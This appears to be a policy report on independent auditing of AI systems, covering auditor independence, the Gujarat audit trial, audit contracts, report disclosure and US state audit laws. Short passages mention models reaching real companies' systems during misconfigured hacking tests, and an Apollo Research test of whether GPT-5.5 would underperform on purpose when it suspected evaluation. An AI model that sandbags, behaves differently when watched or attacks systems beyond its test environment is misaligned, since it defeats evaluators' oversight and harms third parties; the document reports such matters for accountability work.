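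Control over access can be as powerful as control over money, and Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that it shapes an evaluator's entire method. A company can also refuse access to its next model, which matters a great deal to a small organisation that exists to test new models. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may lead assessors to soften their criticism. Paying the auditor from a common fund would not solve this problem, so the auditor also needs a right of access, in law or in a contract. That right has a drawback for the company, which may worry that an auditor who also works for its competitors will pass information to them.

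If a company can end the contract when the draft report looks bad, the public may never learn that there was an audit. The contract can discourage this by making the full fee due on early termination and letting the auditor announce that the work stopped and why. A hospital that commissions an audit would still need a way to dismiss an auditor who missed deadlines or leaked patient data, so the contract should list the acceptable grounds for dismissal.

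The last of these pressures is the prospect of a job, since an auditor who hopes to work for the company may go easy on it. An auditor who used to work there may be judging friends' work or still own shares. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which people may not move between the company and its auditor. This makes hiring harder in a field with so few specialists. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI for outside organisations. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20.

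One proposed compromise would let a recent employee do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor but not lead the audit. Lead auditors should own no shares directly in the company, and everyone else should disclose theirs. Former employees may need time to sell their shares, because many frontier companies are not listed on a stock exchange. A lead auditor could also lead in name only while a subcontractor does the real work. Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which research on financial audits in the UK has linked to better results. Government testers can also have conflicts of interest, since a state may invest in the company it regulates.

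### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on these remedies comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to change how auditors got work and were paid (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and wastewater. On paper, the system had many safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

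But plants often paid less for an audit than the required measurements cost to take. They reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. At least some auditors were evidently skipping readings.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

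| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central fund |
| What was the fee? | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Who checked the auditor's work? | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant |

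To find out how often auditors filed false reports under the old rules, the researchers sent the same colleges to some of those plants near the end of the second year. The colleges found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than readings far below it.

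Under the new rules, the gap shrank by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement does not seem to come from more honest firms joining the trial. This evidence is weaker when the comparison uses the colleges' readings, because there were far fewer of them.

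Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues explain that these plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit.

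The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn more for accuracy, which suggests that the extra pay had its own effect. But every plant under the new rules got that change at the same time, so something else may have caused the rise. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules also depend on each other. With random assignment but no repeat readings, for example, a plant could still bribe whichever auditor it got.

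### What carries over to AI

Gujarat already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors, including certification, a limit on how long a firm could audit the same client and the threat of losing the right to audit. They achieved little while each plant chose and paid its own auditor and nobody checked the readings. This matters for AI audit rules because it is much easier to get companies to accept certification and disclosure than random assignment of auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

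The repeat readings are harder to copy in AI audits. A pollution auditor measures a known chemical against a legal limit, and a college can measure it again ten days later with the same equipment. An AI audit rarely has such a clear limit. Because an AI system's answers vary, a second team would also need the same version of the system and enough trials to tell a false report from chance variation. Brundage and colleagues do suggest that an overseer could check quality by having another auditor redo some audits with equal access. Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder still, because two AI auditors who disagree may both have reasonable grounds.

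Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 active firms in the first year of the trial, all certified to do much the same job. If only two or three organisations can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, choosing between them at random adds little independence. The trial was also backed by a regulator that could shut down a plant for failing to submit an audit or for exceeding the limits, and AI auditors rarely have that kind of backing.

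The Gujarat method looks more practical for organisations that use AI, because many of them run similar systems. Suppose a health ministry oversees 40 hospitals with triage assistants. It could collect a fixed fee from each hospital, assign auditors by lot from a list of qualified firms, and give each audit an independent 20% chance of being repeated by a second team. An auditor who falsified ten audits would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them would be repeated. The risk of being caught would probably deter most firms from falsifying audits, provided that the ministry removed those it caught.

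### Finding someone who can do the work

An independent auditor also needs the expertise to recognise faults. The triage audit needs emergency doctors to judge the answers, a statistician, people who are good at making models fail and someone who can check how the vendor protects patient data. Few firms have all of these specialists. Brundage and colleagues expect specialists to work as subcontractors under a lead auditor, who takes responsibility for the whole audit. They suggest that a large accounting or consulting firm could team up with a small AI testing group. In a large team, however, each member may assume that somebody else has checked the difficult part.

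Buyers should be careful with auditors' credentials from neighbouring fields. Many firms are good at conventional security audits, which cover things like passwords and networks, but Brundage and colleagues say that outside assessment of AI-specific risks, such as someone corrupting the data a model learns from, is far less developed. A hospital buying an AI system should ask for the names of the people who will do the testing and read a report they have written on a similar system. It could also ask them to grade a few sample answers before it signs anything, and then compare their grades with those of its own doctors.

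Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with a basic certificate and extra endorsements for subjects such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. They think recruiting academic researchers, including graduate students, is the quickest way to find more auditors. That would help with the shortage, though many of those students may later apply for jobs at the companies they audited.

### Standards for auditors and a body to oversee them

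The AI Evaluator Forum, which testing organisations founded in December 2025, wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, it bars payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It lets evaluators choose their own methods and measures. It also covers disclosure of who carried out an assessment, what they assessed, and what limits applied to access and publication.

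These conditions would rule out the worst arrangements described above, but they leave the company free to choose and pay its evaluator. The forum's founding members include METR, Transluce and AVERI, so the evaluators wrote their own rules. Several people, including Brundage, worked on both AEF-1 and the paper that recommends it. A hospital can still use the standard as a minimum, and should be suspicious of an auditor who can't meet it.

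ISO/IEC 42006 adds to the general rules for certification bodies by setting requirements for those that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. A firm that meets it should be able to judge how a vendor organises its AI work, but the hospital needs separate evidence that the firm can test a medical chatbot.

Some states are also starting to regulate auditors. Illinois's SB 315 has its own independence rules, and California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026, provides for a state registry of AI auditors. A registry helps buyers find auditors, but being listed is weak evidence of an auditor's skill.

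Even with these measures, an organisation needs to inspect the auditors' work. The US created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to do this for financial audits after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI, whose standards would need government approval. It could accredit auditors, investigate failures, issue fines and withdraw accreditation. They admit that passing the laws would take time, and that a government or the industry could gain control of the body. To reduce that risk, they propose several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries. They suggest that, until the body exists, customers, investors and insurers press companies to use credible auditors. The Gujarat regulator had most of the same powers on paper, so a new overseer would also need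 enough money and staff to repeat audits as well as read the reports.

### When a test causes harm

In 2026, AI models reached the systems of real companies during misconfigured tests, some of them run by the contractor Irregular. Tests of hacking ability are supposed to take place in a closed environment with simulated targets. If the environment allows internet access, a capable model may attack someone who never agreed to take part.

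The contractor may share responsibility for such an accident with others. One organisation may supply the model, another may build the simulated network, and either may monitor the test. A contract should therefore name who isolates the environment, who confirms that the isolation works before the first run, who can stop the test and who informs anyone harmed. An auditor who can't say who has each of these duties should not run the test. The same applies to testing the triage assistant if it can book appointments or write to patient records, since a careless tester could cancel a real patient's appointment.

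Auditors face legal risks even when their tests go well. A company might sue over an honest report that caused its share price to fall. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less money than developers, and may sensibly turn down the most dangerous systems, where outside checks are most useful. Researchers without a contract could lose their accounts or face legal action for reporting a fault, because companies' terms of service, written to prevent misuse, may also forbid the tests that would reveal it.

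The usual proposal is a safe harbour that protects people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Stanford HAI's workshop report *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* calls for such protection. Brundage and colleagues would limit it to testers who disclose faults responsibly and do not take or misuse sensitive information. They also warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. A developer can promise not to sue its testers, but that promise does not bind another company whose systems a test damages. Protection against that company's claims would have to come from the law or insurance, and there is a good argument for leaving careless testers exposed to them.

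### What to put in the contract

Most contracts for AI evaluations are confidential, and companies and evaluators negotiate them one at a time. Brundage and colleagues note that OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing before release, which other buyers can use for comparison. The hospital group should hire the auditor itself and pay a fixed fee. It also needs the vendor's cooperation, so it should write the auditor's rights into the assistant's purchase contract. The vendor has much less reason to agree to them after the sale.

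The contract should record the agreed claims, criteria and system version, and anything the audit leaves out. France's AI evaluation institute, in guidance summarised by UK AISI, advises evaluators with limited resources to identify first which results matter for the decision. The hospital's audit should therefore prioritise missed emergencies over spelling mistakes. The auditor should be free to choose the methods and to widen the scope if something worrying turns up. The hospital should set aside money for this, because an auditor who won't be paid for extra work has a reason not to look further.

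The contract should list the system versions and records open to the auditor, name the staff available for interview, and give dates. A promise of "reasonable access" is likely to produce arguments in the last week before launch. An independent mediator should settle disputes within days, and the auditor should report any refusal of access. The vendor should not watch the tests, keep the questions or train the model on them without the auditor's consent. The auditor should accept clear penalties for leaking patient data or trade secrets.

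The vendor should be able to correct factual errors, such as a wrongly recorded filter setting, before the report is final. It should submit its comments in writing, with evidence, within a fixed period, perhaps ten working days. The auditor decides what to change and includes any remaining objections in the final record, so readers can see whether the vendor corrected facts or tried to soften the findings.

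Finally, the auditor needs the right to publish without permission from the vendor or the hospital, since either may want to avoid embarrassment. The contract can allow redactions for patient data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but it should list these categories and let an arbitrator settle disputes. It should also set a deadline after which the auditor may publish even if nobody has replied. That deadline should fall before the launch date, so patients and doctors can read the findings before they rely on the assistant.

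## Writing the audit report and deciding what to publish

The triage auditor has finished testing, and the contract allows publication before launch. The auditor now has to decide what to put in the report and how much of it to publish.

### What the report must contain

An outsider should be able to tell from the report what the auditor examined, how they reached their conclusion and when to stop relying on it. Brundage and colleagues want every report to cover the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. Auditors should also list what they left out and why, for example because the company refused access. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the circumstances of the testing, such as who chose and paid the auditors and how much time and computing power they had. The table draws on both proposals and uses invented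 details for the triage audit.

| Item | What the triage auditor might write |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 4.2 of the assistant, with its instructions and filter, as it runs on the hospital's web page |
| Dates | Tests from 2 to 27 March; launch planned for 1 May |
| Auditor and funding | Names of the lead auditor and the two emergency doctors who graded the answers; fixed fee from the hospital group; no other work for the vendor |
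| Criteria | The assistant may miss no more than 5% of heart attacks, overall or in any listed patient group; agreed on 10 February |
| Access given and refused | The vendor supplied the filter settings but refused to show its training records |
| Methods | 400 different messages from patients who turned out to be having heart attacks, each sent once; how the doctors settled disagreements |
| Findings | The assistant missed 14 of 400 heart attacks (3.5%), but 12 of the 80 (15%) in women over 65 who did not mention chest pain |
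| Level of confidence | The 95% interval for that group is about 9% to 24%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation; no conclusion about children |
| When the conclusion lapses | After any change to the model, instructions or filter, and in any case after 12 months |
| Company's response | The vendor accepts the finding and says it changed the filter on 9 April; the auditor has not tested the change |

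Under the auditor's own rule, once the vendor repairs the system, the report no longer describes what patients will use, so somebody has to test it again before launch. For every material fault, the report should describe the problem and the evidence needed to show that the company has fixed it, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends. Here, that evidence could come from a second test on new messages from women in the same group.

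An audit report should describe its methods in more detail when the system works through long tasks with tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends stating which tools the model had, how many attempts it got and what the test cost. It cites a UK AISI test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do, but a reader who doesn't know the budget may think it is the most the model can do.

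The auditor should also argue against the report's conclusion. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that reports present the strongest counterarguments to their safety conclusions. The triage auditor might point out that all 400 messages came from patients who reached a hospital, so the test leaves out anyone who died at home.

### How Audit Cards was built

An audit card is a checklist of the background a reader needs to interpret a test. Staufer and colleagues took most of it from published work and refined it through interviews. Their first search found only eight relevant papers, so they widened it to neighbouring fields and ended up with 25. They scored how strongly each paper recommended each of 24 possible items, then grouped the items under three principles and six features. The principles are to justify choices, state assumptions and admit limitations.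 The features are who the auditors were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process (including pay and conflicts of interest), and how others could review or correct the work.

They then held half-hour interviews with ten experts from companies, non-profits and government. They left two out of the analysis because those conversations were off the record and they could not confirm the attributions in time. The other eight helped explain why reports omit so much. Some report writers run out of time, or believe that the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work. People tend to judge evaluators informally, by reputation. Policymakers have little time and often read the reports only for the main points.

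All eight interviewees worked on evaluations or evaluation policy, so a hospital manager or a patient might want a different checklist. Several interviewees said it would help to rank the items for each kind of reader, but Staufer and colleagues leave most of that ranking to later research.

An audit card makes omissions easy to spot. For instance, none of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined stated what would make the results out of date. But even a complete card can't prove that the auditors told the truth. It also doesn't prove that the audit was independent, because Staufer and colleagues count a developer's formal tests of its own model as audits.

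### Four degrees of disclosure

A company can publish the full report, a redacted version, a summary, or only the fact that a test took place. The table shows what the public would learn from each about the triage assistant's failure with older women.

| Degree | What the public reads | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | The assistant missed heart attacks in 12 of 80 women over 65 who did not mention chest pain. The filter sends a message to emergency care only if it contains certain words, listed in an appendix. | Nothing that the auditor recorded |
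| Redacted report | The same figures, but with the explanation of the filter blacked out as a trade secret | The cause, and so any way to judge whether the repair will work or whether the filter misses other illnesses too |
| Summary | "The assistant missed 3.5% of heart attacks, within the agreed limit of 5%. The auditor recommended improvements for some patient groups." | Which patients are in danger, and the fact that the assistant failed one of its criteria |
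| Bare mention | "Independent experts tested the assistant before launch." | Everything else, including whether it passed |

The biggest loss of information is between the redacted report and the summary. A 70-year-old woman with nausea and an aching jaw could learn from the redacted report that she should ignore the assistant and call an ambulance. The summary would probably reassure her, even though it contains no false statements.

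Brundage and colleagues would let a company publish a summary of the audit if the auditor attests that it is fair. The triage auditor should refuse to attest to this one. They would give the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes a public statement with required sections on the boundaries of the evaluation, the overall result and the limitations. This statement would help the woman with the aching jaw only if it also had a required section on failed criteria.

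An audit report should explain any redactions because readers can't judge the missing material themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that the developer have narrow redaction rights, and that the evaluators control the text and explain whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

 

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends detailed public reports on these terms at least once a quarter. Some laws also limit what a company may redact, and Illinois's SB 315 has its own rules.

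The same paper discusses an exit clause, which would let a developer stop publication and leave only a statement that the review took place. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it lets them hide bad findings. It also makes good reports less informative. Suppose ten companies agree to audits and the four with the worst results use the clause. The public then sees six favourable reports and might conclude that the industry is doing well. Readers could treat the other four statements as a warning only if they knew the clause existed.

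A company can get much the same power from an ordinary confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors, who must submit their publications for written approval. OpenAI says it reviews them for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors have published reports after such a review, including METR on GPT-5. But under the excerpted terms, findings from a model that OpenAI has not yet released are confidential, so nobody outside can read them before launch unless OpenAI agrees. The terms of the contract are confidential too, so an assessor may not be free to explain what it had to leave out.

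### The case for publication

Supporters of publication argue that people at risk have no other way to check the system, that buyers can use the reports to compare products, and that publication makes auditors answerable for their work. All three claims are sound, but there are objections to each that affect how much to publish.

A patient who types a few symptoms into the triage assistant learns almost nothing about how often it fails, and she had no say in which vendor the hospital chose. Most patients will never read an audit report, but their doctors, patient groups and journalists can read it for them.

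A published report might help someone cause harm, for example by describing a way to make a model explain how to build a weapon. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to send such methods securely to the developer or to trusted government bodies, and to give the public only a general description of the tests. The risk is a good reason to withhold the method, but a poor one to withhold the fact that the safeguards failed. If even that fact would attract attackers, the auditor can delay publishing it for a fixed period while the company repairs the fault. The risk is small for the triage assistant, since an attacker gains little from knowing that it misses heart attacks in older women.

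Publication may also reassure people too much. Patients may hear that the assistant "passed an audit" and trust it with illnesses that nobody tested. OpenAI describes an Apollo Research test of GPT-5.5 that shows how selective reporting could make this worse. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test. A reader who learned only about the correct answers would be more confident than the evidence allows. Keeping the report secret wouldn't prevent false reassurance, because the company could still advertise the audit. The remedy is to publish the doubts beside the result, in language patients can follow.

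If the triage report is published, a second hospital can read it before choosing a product instead of paying for the same tests again. But small differences between scores may be due to chance. ISED Canada gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87 may be no better. Two auditors may also have used different questions or graded the answers differently, so buyers need the methods as well as the scores.

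Vendors may object that these details are trade secrets, but much of what a buyer needs is not very secret, since any customer could measure the failure rate after buying the product. The objection is stronger when the cause of the failure is itself secret, as with the triage filter's word list. The auditor can then report that the filter depends on particular words, without listing them, so that the second hospital knows what to test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests that private versions of a report give the developer and the deployer the findings about their own systems, but not each other's confidential information.

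Publishing all 400 messages would also let the vendor train the assistant on them before the next audit. ISED Canada recommends keeping some test questions private and describing how the evaluators wrote and checked them, perhaps with a few made-up examples. Developers can use published questions to generate similar training material, so evaluators may have to keep a large share private, though they still disagree about how much. Outsiders can't look for mistakes in private questions, but a second auditor could check them under a confidentiality agreement.

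Auditors also have more reason to be careful when other experts can read their work. A heart specialist might notice that the triage test included too few people with diabetes, who are more likely to have a heart attack without chest pain. If only the vendor and the hospital see the report, the auditors could repeat that mistake in the next audit.

One objection to publishing is that employees will say less to an auditor if their words might become public. Staufer and colleagues faced this problem in their own interviews and let the experts choose how anonymous to be. An auditor can likewise publish a conclusion drawn from several interviews without names or quotations, though in a small team colleagues may still guess who said what. An engineer who wants to describe a rushed safety test probably worries more about her manager than about the public, and the manager may get the full report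 even if it isn't published. Auditors should therefore withhold their interview notes from the company as well as from the public.

These objections justify withholding attack methods, some test questions, a few technical secrets and the identities of staff, but not the fact that the assistant failed a criterion or which patients the failure puts at risk.

### Whether a regulator's access matters more

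Some would prioritize giving regulators the full report over publishing it. A regulator can read the passages that are too dangerous to publish, demand more evidence and, where the law allows, stop the launch. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that regulators receive reports that are as complete as reasonably possible, while public summaries may omit intellectual property and details that threaten public safety. It adds that developers should generally not withhold important safety information from a regulator with legal authority solely because it is confidential. Penetration-testing reports, which describe how hired testers broke into a computer system, are already rarely published.

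This view is persuasive for the most dangerous findings. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a competent official with the full report can do more about it than the public can with a summary. But the official has to read the report, understand it and be willing to act. Gujarat's regulator received an audit report from each plant every year, and many of the readings were still false. A government may also want a model released for economic or military reasons. In many places, no regulator has the power to demand the report.

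A regulator's access also does little to help the woman with the aching jaw, who has to decide tonight whether to trust the assistant. An auditor can send the full text to the regulator and publish a redacted version on the same day. If a country can have only one kind of access at first, the regulator's probably matters more for weapons risks, provided the regulator can stop a release. For a hospital's chatbot, publication is likely to protect more people.

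### How to judge whether an assessment is published

Companies often say that independent experts have assessed a system. A reader can check such a claim in five steps.

1. Find out who signed the document. A named auditor should take responsibility for the findings. A company's thanks to unnamed "external experts" is only a bare mention.
2. Find the version. The document should identify the system closely enough to compare it with the one in use, including its safeguards.
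3. Compare the dates. Note when the tests ended, when the document came out and when the system first served real people, counting any pilot with real patients as use. An audit can take place before launch and still come out too late for patients to use it.
4. Look for the method and the failures. The document should explain what the auditors did, how many trials they ran and what went wrong. If it reports no failures, the number and variety of the trials matter even more.
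5. Check the redactions. The document should show where text is missing, give the reason, and include the auditor's view on whether the missing text affects the conclusion.

A document counts as a published assessment only if anyone can read it and it names the system, the assessor, the method and the findings. If it doesn't give the exact version of the system, readers can't safely apply it to the product they are using. A document released after launch still counts, but the public did not have it before the system was in use. Unexplained redactions don't disqualify a document, though readers should give less weight to any conclusion that depends on the missing text.

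The triage summary fails because it does not name the auditor or the method. The redacted report passes if the auditor explains how the missing passages about the filter affect the conclusion. But it describes the assistant as it was before 9 April, so patients also need the results of the second test.

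## Laws and agreements for developers of the most capable models

The hospital group can write an auditor's rights into its contract with the vendor, but it is too small a customer to demand the same from the company that built the underlying model. Governments can require audits by law, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to order the largest AI developers to undergo independent ones. Other governments have asked for less or have relied on voluntary commitments.

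The table puts four questions to each law, bill and agreement as it stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Must the assessor be independent? | Must the work come before deployment? | Must anyone publish the result? | Since when does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for a yearly audit | No; only the company's own report is due by launch | Yes, a summary and a redacted report | Launch reports from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
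| California SB 53 | No audit required | The company's own report is due by launch | Yes, but only the company's account | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Yes, for auditors who want state recognition; nobody has to hire one | No | No | Signed in September 2026; criteria originally due by 1 January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | The company's own report is due by launch | Yes, but only the company's account | 1 January 2027 |
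| New York A11636 | Yes, for a yearly check | No | Yes, a summary | Not law |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Yes, with licensed assessors for the largest companies | Assessment would be yearly or continuous | Companies would publish their frameworks | Not law |
| Virginia SB 384 | Orders a study of the idea | No | No | Enacted in 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for evaluations, with two exceptions | Yes, as a rule | A summary, where necessary | Voluntary; the law behind it has applied since August 2025 |
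| White House Accord | Yes | No | No; reports go to a board committee | Voluntary, since 29 September 2026 |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Outsiders work inside the company | Possible, but each agreement differs | Depends on the agreement | Voluntary, since September 2026 |

None of these laws and agreements legally requires developers to complete an independent audit of a new model and publish the findings before releasing it. The EU code comes closest, but it asks for an evaluation, not a full audit, and the public may see only a summary.

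### Who needs an audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

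The Act covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It requires audits only for "large frontier developers", which are companies that train such a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The Act addresses catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

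The triage assistant could miss hundreds of heart attacks over a year, one patient at a time, without creating a catastrophic risk under the Act. The hospital could therefore learn from an Illinois audit whether the model's developer keeps its promises about weapons and cyberattacks, but not whether the model gives sound medical advice.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

From 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities, when it adds safeguards, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the risks of models that only the company's own staff use.

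The auditor checks whether the company has complied with this part of the Act, which mostly means whether it did what it promised in its own framework. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once a model can guide a beginner through every step of making a biological weapon without error. Almost no model would reach that threshold, and some that fell short would still be very dangerous. An auditor could confirm that the company ran its tests and applied its rule correctly, but the Act would not require the auditor to judge whether the rule was sensible.

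The auditor's job extends somewhat beyond the framework. The same part of the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company stated in a system card that a model had failed a dangerous task, but its records showed that the model had succeeded, the auditor should report the discrepancy. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have enough authority to carry it out.

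### Why the audit is not a check before release

Illinois requires an annual audit, but developers don't have to wait for it before releasing a model. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If a developer hired its auditor in January 2028, launched a model in March and received the audit report in November, it would then have 30 days to publish. People could therefore use the model for nine months before they could read any of the auditor's findings.

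Developers must write and publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card can serve as this report. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators could apparently say so and still comply.

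The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not count. A company could use a powerful model in its own research for months without a transparency report. It would instead send the state emergency agency a summary of its assessments of the risks from this use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

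The law as enacted requires large developers to register with the state from 1 January 2027 but delays both the framework and the audit until 2028. A company that becomes large enough after the audit duty starts has 90 days before the duty applies to it. Legal summaries differ on when the law takes effect. Cooley gives 1 January 2028 for the whole law, while DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027, with only the audit provisions delayed.

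### The auditor's independence and access

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models. The report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

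But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act has no accreditation system, no limit on how many years an auditor may serve the same company and no cooling-off period for staff who want to move between auditor and developer. The Gujarat factories also chose and paid their auditors, with poor results.

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the Act. The company may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention a right to run tests on a model. An auditor could argue that checking a result sometimes requires repeating the test, but the company could dispute this, so the contract should settle it beforehand.

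### Who sees the Illinois report

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. The report must explain the auditor's method and describe any material failure to comply. This is far more than most developers now publish about outside reviews. But the Act doesn't require the report to list the model versions the auditor examined, so readers may not be able to connect the findings with a particular product.

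The developer makes the redactions and may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Where secrecy allows, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Read literally, the Act lets an auditor check the redactions in the developer's earlier documents, because the audit covers the part of the law that contains the redaction rule. But the developer redacts the audit report after the auditor delivers it, and no independent person has to approve those redactions before publication.

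State officials may not see any more of an audit report than the public does. The developer sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the emergency agency, and DLA Piper reads the Act as giving no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. The text supports this reading, since it gives the two offices access on request but "with redactions". But the Act also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during an investigation. The developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so it should still exist if a court asks for it.

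A company that skips its audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring the case. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million, so the fine for skipping the first audit might be no higher than the cost of an audit at that level. Most companies would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

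### California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as sharing one template. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Both require large developers to publish a framework, issue transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but neither requires an independent audit.

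SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that lawmakers can use for later rules. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November review of the law's first year, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. This is a reasonable start when officials know less than the companies do. But an official who has only a company's summary has little to compare it with, and incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong.

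California has since begun to prepare for audits but has not required any. SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set the criteria for becoming one by 1 January 2028, and must consider technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. That company may pay the auditor market rates if the payment does not depend on the results.

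The law states that no developer or deployer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. It offers a small incentive instead. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant to the case but does not decide it. The organisations must report yearly to the state on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at any company.

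A companion law, AB 1405, sets up the register of auditors. Nine days after signing both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations on site at frontier companies. The order convened an expert group to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, so California may yet require audits.

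A New York bill, A11636, would go further than SB 813. It would require large developers to hire a "third party verifier" every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. An Assembly committee introduced the bill on 29 July 2026, and it went to the Committee on Science and Technology (New York State Assembly, 2026).

The New York bill differs from the Illinois law in ways that fix some of the weaknesses described above:

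- The verifier would report where a framework is too vague to check, whether the company's redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements contradict the findings.
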